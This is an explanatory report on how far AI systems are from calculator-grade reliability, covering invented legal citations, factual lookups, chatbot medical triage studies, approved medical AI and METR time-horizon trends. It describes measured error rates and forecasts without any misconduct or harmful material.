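Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, and the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000.

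The tracker's count isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many citations those contained. The eightfold rise seems more likely to reflect more lawyers using AI, or more judges and opponents looking for fakes, than worse tools, since some leading models now guess much less than they did. The count does show that many professionals with a duty to check their sources acted on AI answers without checking them.

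### Limits that no model removes

Better training can reduce guessing and misreading. Some errors would remain even if a model recalled or copied every source perfectly.

A correct answer can become wrong when the facts change. Suppose a country's finance minister changes every four years on average. If the system's source takes a day to catch up, its answer will be out of date for about one day in 1,461, or nearly 700 times in a million questions asked at random times. To get below one in a million, the source would have to be updated within about two minutes of each change. In practice the error rate would be higher, because people ask about a minister most often just after a change.

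A system can avoid this problem by adding a date to its answer. The question of who was finance minister on 1 March has a fixed answer, at least once the records for that day are complete, but most people want to know who holds the post now.

**Sources contain errors.** Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training text, although later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A system that looks facts up also repeats errors in its sources. If a reference work has one wrong entry in 10,000, a system that copies it perfectly will make about 100 errors in a million answers. Comparing two reference works will catch many of these, but not the ones that one work copied from the other.

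**Some questions are ambiguous.** Somebody may ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about mobile phones. Kalai and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake that nobody could identify from the question and answer alone, and their theory excludes such cases. If one question in 1,000 has two equally common meanings and the system always picks one of them, it will answer the wrong question for 500 people in a million.

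As in the retirement problem, a careful system could ask what the user means or state its assumption. But almost any question might have two meanings, so a system that asked for clarification every time would be tiresome to use.

### Lookups that could meet the standard

To be as reliable as a calculator, a lookup system would need to work like the database Kalai and colleagues imagine. It would answer only a limited list of questions, each with a record that defines the right answer, and decline all others. An ordinary program should also copy the answer from the record, because a language model could change a digit or a name when rewriting it.

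| Lookup | What defines the right answer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol or atomic number of a chemical element | A fixed table of 118 elements | Very little, once people have checked the table |
| A central bank's official exchange rate on a past date | The figure the bank published | The user wants a market rate or another date |
| Whether a quotation appears in a given court decision | The court's published text | Copying errors, or a later correction by the court |
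| Who holds a public office today | An official register | The register is out of date |

The table of elements is the safest case because it is short enough for several people to check every entry, and its contents almost never change. Anyone can also test the program on every question it accepts, so three million sample questions are unnecessary.

Exchange rates and court decisions are harder because there are too many records for people to check by hand. But the official text is the standard. If the question is what rate the bank published, the published figure is right by definition, even if the bank miscalculated it. A program can then compare its copy with the original digit by digit.

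AI's answers about who holds a public office probably can't become as reliable as a calculator's without a lookup, unless the question is about a past date or about what the register listed at a stated time. The same applies to share prices, opening hours, medical guidelines and most other facts that people look up because they change.

A language model can still cause errors if it chooses which record to open. For example, a user who asks about Georgia may mean the country or the US state. A form with fixed fields avoids this problem because the user selects the record directly, but then the system hardly needs AI. The same kind of error can occur in arithmetic word problems, where the model has to choose which calculation to run.

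Legal citations show how a narrow lookup could make a less reliable system safer. A program could search a court database for every case a draft cites, and reject any whose name and reference number don't match a real decision. It could then search the decision's text for each quotation. These checks would accept almost no invented cases or quotations, and would probably have caught all 15 cases and eight quotations in the filing that led to the $110,000 sanctions. They might reject a few real cases missing from the database, but a lawyer could look those up by hand.

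Neither check can show that a real case supports the lawyer's argument. A draft might accurately quote a judge who was describing the losing side's position, or cite a decision that a higher court later overturned. A database can flag many overturned decisions, but someone still has to read the case to learn what the quoted sentence meant.

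## Could AI judge how urgently patients need care without a clinician checking?

AI cannot yet safely judge how urgently patients need care without a clinician checking. In one set of 2026 tests, popular chatbots underestimated the urgency of 8% to 22% of high-risk cases. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but competent clinicians disagree about how urgent many cases are, so an error rate of one in a million has no clear meaning for those cases. A more sensible test is whether AI would harm fewer patients than current care does. Regulators have already let a few medical AI systems act alone on roughly that basis.

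### Two kinds of mistake

Nurses triage patients, or sort them by urgency, on arrival at an emergency department. People also triage themselves when they decide whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Under-triage, which means judging a condition less urgent than it is, can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that over-triage, or judging a condition more urgent than it is, takes staff and beds away from sicker patients and makes crowding worse.

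If 5% of a million patients are emergencies, a system that catches 99% of those 50,000 emergencies still misses 500. To miss only one, it would have to catch 99.998%. It could catch them all by sending everyone to hospital, but 950,000 people would go unnecessarily. The table compares four invented systems.

| System | Emergencies missed | Other patients sent to hospital | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
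| Sends everyone | 0 | 950,000 | 5% |
| Catches 99%, with false alarms for 20% of the rest | 500 | 190,000 | 81% |
| Catches 95%, with false alarms for 5% of the rest | 2,500 | 47,500 | 95% |
| Sends nobody | 50,000 | 0 | 95% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to safety in triage. If 5% of patients have emergencies, a system that sends nobody to hospital is 95% accurate. A system that judges 95% of emergencies and 95% of other cases correctly is equally accurate, but the first system misses 20 times as many emergencies. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models had an overall accuracy of 89%, but half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. A system that sent everyone to hospital would be 50% accurate on that test, compared with 5% in the earlier example.

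Many triage systems give each patient a score, and someone sets the threshold at which a patient counts as an emergency. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise these systems by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency departments and found an AUC of 0.874, so the systems ranked about one pair in eight the wrong way round. They projected that AI would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases in every 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections rest on assumptions about thresholds and case mix, not on observed patients.

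A system can also leave the unclear cases to someone else. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. At an error margin of 5%, the best model could decide early on, for about half of users, whether they had an emergency. The other half would have to answer more questions. But 5% is 50,000 errors in a million, and a stricter margin would leave more cases undecided.

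### Why the right answer is often uncertain

Nurses' triage decisions often look wrong in hindsight. In a 2023 analysis of 5.3 million emergency visits in northern California, researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, estimated that nurses had rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. Of the patients who later needed a life-stabilising intervention, nurses had placed only 66% in the two most urgent of the five categories.

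Even these figures are less reliable than they look, because the researchers inferred how urgent each case had been from the care the patient later received, which depended partly on the nurse's decision. A patient who stays at home and gets worse may also go somewhere else for care, so the hospital may never hear about it.

Doctors can agree closely on urgency if they work from the same guidelines. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assigned a level of urgency to 60 written cases used to test the consumer service ChatGPT Health. Their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But they could accept two neighbouring levels as correct, and did so for half of the cases.

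A doctor from outside that group often disagreed with it. In their reply to the study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked a physician to reconsider 15 disputed chatbot answers to the same cases. The physician's own choice fell within the range the original study accepted on only six of them. Those were deliberately hard cases, so the disagreement rate for ordinary patients would be much lower.

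Some tests avoid disagreement by leaving out the cases that cause it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford study of how the public uses chatbots, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors revise ten scenarios until all three agreed on the best course of action. This gives a clear answer key, but real triage also includes unclear cases. Because of those cases, triage ranks last of the four domains in how well anyone can check an answer.

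### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing it two days later. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with measurements such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and sometimes had a friend offer an opinion. Testing all 60 versions under each of the 16 combinations produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

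In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%). It also recommended more care than needed in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, usually a scheduled appointment and never a trip to the emergency department.

The much-discussed 52% figure rests on only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that breathing was failing, but played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it never rated a case as less urgent than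 it was. If those responses were independent, the rule of three would support an error rate below about 2.3%, but they were variations on just eight written cases.

Irrelevant details sometimes changed the responses. In borderline cases, the share of responses that changed the level of urgency rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend's opinion was included, although nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable. For a patient who reported suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but never appeared when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger.

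### How the answer format changes the error rate

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that part of the measured failure came from the test itself. They gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without the variations in race, sex and so on. They kept the medical facts fixed but changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, under-triage varied threefold:

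| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels. When the cases were in patients' words, every prose answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The judges scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no level for same-day care outside an emergency department. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them.

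Having to pick a letter can also make models look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. When they had to choose a letter, they were right only four, six and zero times out of 25, respectively.

These results make the 52% figure hard to generalise, but they don't show that the models are safe. Most responses in every format under-triaged one asthma case that was described only by its symptoms. The reviewing physician thought care within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate for that case, while Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating the cases ChatGPT Health missed. Advice to test for ketones is also safe only if the patient can do the test and does it.

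Tests on other illnesses have also found frequent errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three chatbots answered respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each. In each chatbot's 50 responses about high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With so few responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

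A chatbot could pass its doubtful cases to a clinician if its stated confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency. Sending only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of those errors.

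### What patients leave out

In written test cases, the chatbot already has all the important information about the patient. Bean and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people have to provide that information themselves. In late 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a scenario. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected.

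When the models received the full scenario directly, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

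Information got lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answers. Small differences in wording also changed the chatbots' advice. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

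Developers can't easily find these problems without recruiting real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The three chatbots are now old, and newer ones are probably better at getting patients to share details they haven't mentioned. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the prose answers included at least one question for the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply, so a fairer test would let the conversation continue.

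Even a very good model can work only with the information it receives. A patient may not notice a symptom, may be too confused to describe it, or may have no way to measure their blood oxygen. Someone having a heart attack may report indigestion. A nurse in the room might see that they are pale and sweating, but a chatbot that receives only text would not. In the ketoacidosis cases, when the patient's message included laboratory results, all 12 prose answers from the six models directed the patient to the emergency department. Without the results, only three or six of the 12 did, depending on which judge scored them.

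Suppose one emergency patient in 100 leaves out the fact that reveals the emergency, and no reasonable question brings it out. Among the million patients in the earlier example, a model with perfect medical judgement would still miss 500 emergencies. It could catch them only by sending many more people with mild-sounding symptoms to hospital. Cameras and home monitors could provide some of the missing information, but someone has to own them and use them correctly.

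### Why Microsoft's diagnosis scores do not measure triage safety

AI does better at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors. One doctor ranks the possible diseases, for example, and another looks for evidence against the most likely one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

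*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can ask questions or order tests. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. When the system settles on a diagnosis, a third model grades it from one to five, and four or more counts as correct.

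That grading doesn't measure urgency. If a system confuses two kinds of stroke, the patient still goes to hospital, but if it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the patient may die at home. Each error counts as one wrong diagnosis, so a system that scores 80% could be making many dangerous errors or almost none.

Triage also comes earlier, since it determines who gets scans and blood tests and how soon, whereas MAI-DxO can order those tests before it answers. The journal cases involve patients who were ill enough to need extensive investigation, so they are little help in estimating how often the system would raise a false alarm over a minor complaint. And the model holding the case file is much more helpful than a real patient, because it answers in precise clinical language and makes up a finding that fits the case when the file doesn't cover a question.

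Another *Science* study, from April, came closer to testing triage. Researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, gave an OpenAI model real emergency records and graded its diagnoses at three points, starting with triage. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But Smithsonian magazine notes that the model worked only from written records, so someone else had already gathered the facts. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly.

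### Trials in real clinics

In most trials with real patients, a clinician has stayed in charge. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises one such trial, in which nurses using an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This supports using AI to advise clinicians, but doesn't show what would happen if the tool's decisions went unchecked.

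*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without advice from a language model. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had AI advice and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI advice lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

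The Kenyan researchers also asked experts to review 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings. The experts rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, an AI acting alone on such advice would make about 42,000 questionable decisions per million. But the clinicians did not reliably separate good advice from bad. They fully followed the advice in only a fifth of cases, and the experts judged 72% of their decisions to follow or depart from it unjustified.

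Trials of this size can reveal little about rare harms. In Kenya, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. In a smaller study in *The Lancet*, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot before their appointments while doctors watched live. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the final diagnosis in more than half of cases. Even if none of the 98 patients came to harm, that would show only that the rate of harm was below about 3%.

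### Near-zero error, or fewer harms than current care

There are two ways to decide when AI could triage patients alone. A strict regulator would wait until the AI almost never missed an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues lean this way, although they set no numerical limit. They want evidence that consumer tools handle emergencies safely before the tools are widely released, and suggest that governments could require testing like that for medical devices.

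A strong reason to hold AI triage to a strict standard is that one model may serve millions of people and make the same mistake with all of them. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of the asthma case without measurements in 15 of 16 variants. Nurses make mistakes too, but if one nurse misjudges a patient's symptoms, the next may give better advice. A patient at home also has nobody to catch the chatbot's error, which can be fatal in an emergency.

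The alternative is to compare AI with the care that patients get now. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, takes this approach in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He writes that the real test will be triage in practice, where human clinicians still do better. The argument for this standard is that waiting for a better AI also leads to deaths. If current care missed 2,500 emergencies per million patients and an AI missed 500, waiting for an AI that missed only one would mean 2,000 avoidable misses per million patients in the meantime.

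Whether AI would be an improvement depends on what the patient would otherwise use, which is a trained nurse in an emergency department but may be a search engine at home at night. Across all four groups in the Oxford study, people chose the right course of action only 43% of the time, so a chatbot could improve on that and still be far worse than a nurse. The comparison also has to cover the person and the chatbot together, because the models did better than 43% when they worked alone, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

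Researchers could also realistically test whether an AI causes fewer harms than current care. Suppose current care misses 1% of emergencies and the AI misses 0.5%. With 100,000 patients in each group, 5% of whom have emergencies, researchers would expect about 50 misses under current care and 25 with the AI, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With 5,000 patients in each group, they would expect two or three misses against one or two, too few to show whether the AI was safer. To show that an AI misses at most one patient in a million, they would need about three million patients with known outcomes and no misses.

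Comparison with current care is therefore the better standard for triage, as long as testers count under-triage separately from over-triage. They should also look for kinds of emergency that the AI misses every time. An AI that missed fewer emergencies overall but sent home every patient with a certain kind of asthma attack would need fixing before use.

### Medical AI that already acts alone

Regulators have already approved medical AI that makes far more than one error in a million. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It tells clinic staff whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without needing a clinician to interpret the images. In a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites, it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those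 without it. The targets set before the trial were 85% and 82.5%.

IDx-DR therefore misses about 128,000 in every million patients who have the disease. The regulator accepted this for a narrow use, in adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinal damage. The system gives no result if the photographs are too poor. Many people with diabetes would otherwise skip their eye examination. Patients the system clears should return for another test in a year, and because the disease usually develops slowly, that test has a good chance of catching what the first one missed. For someone with meningitis, a repeat test a year later would be too late.

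ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is closer to triage because it decides only the cases that look clearest. It received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and it passes all the others to one. In 2023, Danish researchers published a test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It reported one of 617 X-rays with critical abnormalities as normal, whereas radiologists' routine reports had missed 39 of 597. That is an excellent result if the standard is fewer harms than current care.

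But ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of the total. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, most of them not critical, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it reported as normal was actually abnormal. That share would be lower at a clinic with healthier patients, because 72% of the X-rays in the Danish test were abnormal.

A similar approval for triage might cover a short list of complaints and require the system to pass unclear cases to a nurse. The maker would have to follow up the patients whom the system advised to stay at home, since it could have missed emergencies among them. Part of such a system could be as reliable as a calculator. If a written protocol sends everyone with certain symptoms to hospital, an ordinary program can apply it to a form with tick boxes, and engineers can test every combination of answers.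 The program would still give the wrong advice to someone who ticks "indigestion" while having a heart attack.

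## When could each domain reach the standard?

Narrow versions of arithmetic, formal proof and factual lookup already meet the standard of one error in a million, or could within a few years. Calculation problems written in ordinary words could reach it between about 2029 and 2040 if current trends continue. No evidence supports a date for open factual questions or for triage without a clinician. Better models won't remove ambiguous questions, facts that change, or disagreements between doctors.

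### Halving the error rate thirteen times

Suppose an AI gets 1% of its answers wrong and its error rate halves at regular intervals. To reach one error in a million answers, it must make 10,000 times fewer mistakes, which takes 13.3 halvings (log₂ 10,000). Each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in errors, takes 3.3 halvings.

| Errors halve every | Time per nine | Time from 1% to one in a million |
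|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 20 months | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 13.3 years |

So the date depends mostly on how fast errors halve, and few tests have measured that. One that has is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. On its original questions, Google's leading model got about 43% of its answers wrong in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon got 13% wrong roughly a year later, which is one halving every seven months. At that pace, Google would need another ten years to reach one error in a million. But Argon made fewer mistakes partly by declining about half of the questions, and if a developer kept reducing errors that way, its model would end up answering almost nothing. OpenAI's models showed no similar fall in guessing.

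Errors on Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of easy questions, fell faster. GPT-6.2 Astra made about a sixth as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, so errors halved about 2.5 times in roughly half a year. The way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates this gain.

### Why the trend could stop early

An error rate stops falling when further progress doesn't fix the cause of the remaining errors. Suppose one question in 10,000 is ambiguous and the model always picks the wrong meaning, while its other errors start at 0.99% and halve every six months. After two years, the total error rate is 0.072%, compared with 0.0625% if the whole error rate had halved every six months. A test with 10,000 questions would show about seven errors instead of six, which could easily be chance. After 6.6 years, the model would make 101 errors per million questions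 instead of one, and 100 of them would come from ambiguous questions.

Something like this happened with MNIST, an old test in which computers read handwritten digits. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) notes that the best models levelled off at about 99.9%, and that nobody could usefully measure anything higher because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous. One reader replied that existing models could probably reach six or seven nines if they answered "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Another doubted that models could recognise which images those were, which they would need to do for abstaining to help.

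Mistakes that a model repeats every time, or that many models share, can stop a trend in the same way. Developers can fix these mistakes once they find them, so the limits may not be permanent, but rarer mistakes usually take longer to show up.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the longest record of progress on comparable tasks. A time horizon is how long a software task would take a human if AI agents can complete tasks of that length at a given success rate.

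METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over an hour at 80%. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% figures for recent models by up to 20%. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

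The time horizon has been doubling faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that it doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar doubling time, 4.8 months, on a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

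These doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

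A steady doubling time so far doesn't guarantee the same pace later. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves fit the data equally well. On the simplest curve, AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while a curve that bends upwards puts that date between July 2028 and March 2032.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, because a program has to be able to score them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress continued on tasks with checkable answers but lagged on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

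The gap is bigger for real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months if horizons double every four months, and by about three years if they double every seven. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the lag.

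### From half the time to almost always

A model that succeeds half the time is far less reliable than a calculator. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, but only four reliably. To estimate how long a task such a model can complete at higher success rates, researchers need a formula that relates success rate to task length.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then declines like radioactivity. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

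P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks, because it would have to get through two 12-hour stretches without failing. Setting the formula equal to 0.99 gives a 99% time horizon of t = h × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about h/69. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. METR's original study found that horizons doubled every seven months, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about two years. Ord therefore estimated that each extra nine, at a fixed task length, would take two more years.

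The assumption of constant risk turned out to be doubtful. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had probably refuted it. Hamilton used a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall length of task the agent can handle, and k shows how the risk of failure changes during a task. If k is 1, the risk is constant and we get Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

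If two agents have the same 50% time horizon, the one whose risk of failure falls during a task will fail less often on tasks longer than that horizon and more often on shorter ones. With a 12-hour horizon, for example, an agent with constant risk fails about 1% of the time on a ten-minute task, while one with k = 0.6 fails about 5% of the time. Ord concluded that 99% time horizons are probably even shorter than the half-life formula suggests. The table applies both formulas to a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

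| Success rate | Horizon if risk is constant | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9999% | 0.06 seconds | 8 millionths of a second |

METR's own estimate for Opus 4.6 at 80% success, just over an hour, is lower than either formula predicts. The figures in the bottom row show how far these agents are from calculator-grade reliability on the kind of work METR tests. They aren't realistic measurements, since nobody does a task in 8 millionths of a second. For the 99.9999% horizon to reach one minute, it would have to double about ten times if risk is constant, and about 23 times if k is 0.6. If it doubles every four to seven months from early 2026, it would reach one minute between 2029 and 2031 with constant risk, and between 2033 and 2039 with k at 0.6.

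The data aren't enough to tell which formula is right. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% time horizon 20 times as long. He slightly prefers Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

There may also be no simple formula for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. For the same reason, cutting a 30-minute job into much shorter ones may not make an agent much more reliable at each.

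These models can be used to estimate how fast errors halve. If risk is constant, the error rate on a short task halves each time the horizon doubles, which happens every four to seven months. If k is 0.6, halving the error rate takes about 1.7 doublings, or seven to 12 months. These rates are for software agents, and it's a guess that errors on other questions fall at a similar pace. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

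### Progress compared with people

Holding AI to a fixed 99% success rate may seem unfair, because METR's human testers did much worse on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a little more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks.

Fixed thresholds can also understate progress relative to people. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Up to late 2025, the longest tasks on which the best models matched the testers doubled in length about every two months, much faster than the 50% horizon grew. However, the testers may have had too little incentive to finish, and a stronger group would shrink the models' lead.

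The argument that AI is wrong less often than people matters where the alternative to AI is a person, as in triage, but it doesn't bring AI closer to the calculator standard. Someone who wants to act on answers without checking them needs to know how often the answers are wrong, not just that a person would be wrong more often.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, expected developers to have largely eliminated hallucination by 2025. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected the problem to be much less severe within about two years.

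Tests of factual recall and news answers, published in late 2025, showed that Suleyman was wrong. Altman's prediction is harder to judge because it was vaguer. Models improved a lot over those two years, but users still couldn't rely on them for facts.

Forecasts of what AI could do at its best have missed in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of about 2.3 hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, guessed more than 100 hours, and expected METR to struggle to write tasks long enough to test that guess.

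These are only a few cases, but they suggest treating forecasts about what AI will be able to do differently from forecasts that its errors will disappear. One success is enough to show that an agent can complete a very long task. A forecast that errors will disappear is much harder to fulfil, because it has to hold for strange and badly worded questions as well as ordinary ones.

### Self-driving cars

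Self-driving cars were impressive years before people could trust them. Google's project began in 2009, but the public could not ride in its cars without a safety driver until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

In 2022 alyssavance blamed such delays on the gap between average and worst-case performance. Americans have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so if drivers make 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is a fatal mistake. Readers objected that few of those decisions could be fatal, since a driver who drifts out of a lane can usually steer back. The estimate therefore overstates human drivers' precision, but it still explains why a system that was right 99.9% of the time on a benchmark was not ready to drive.

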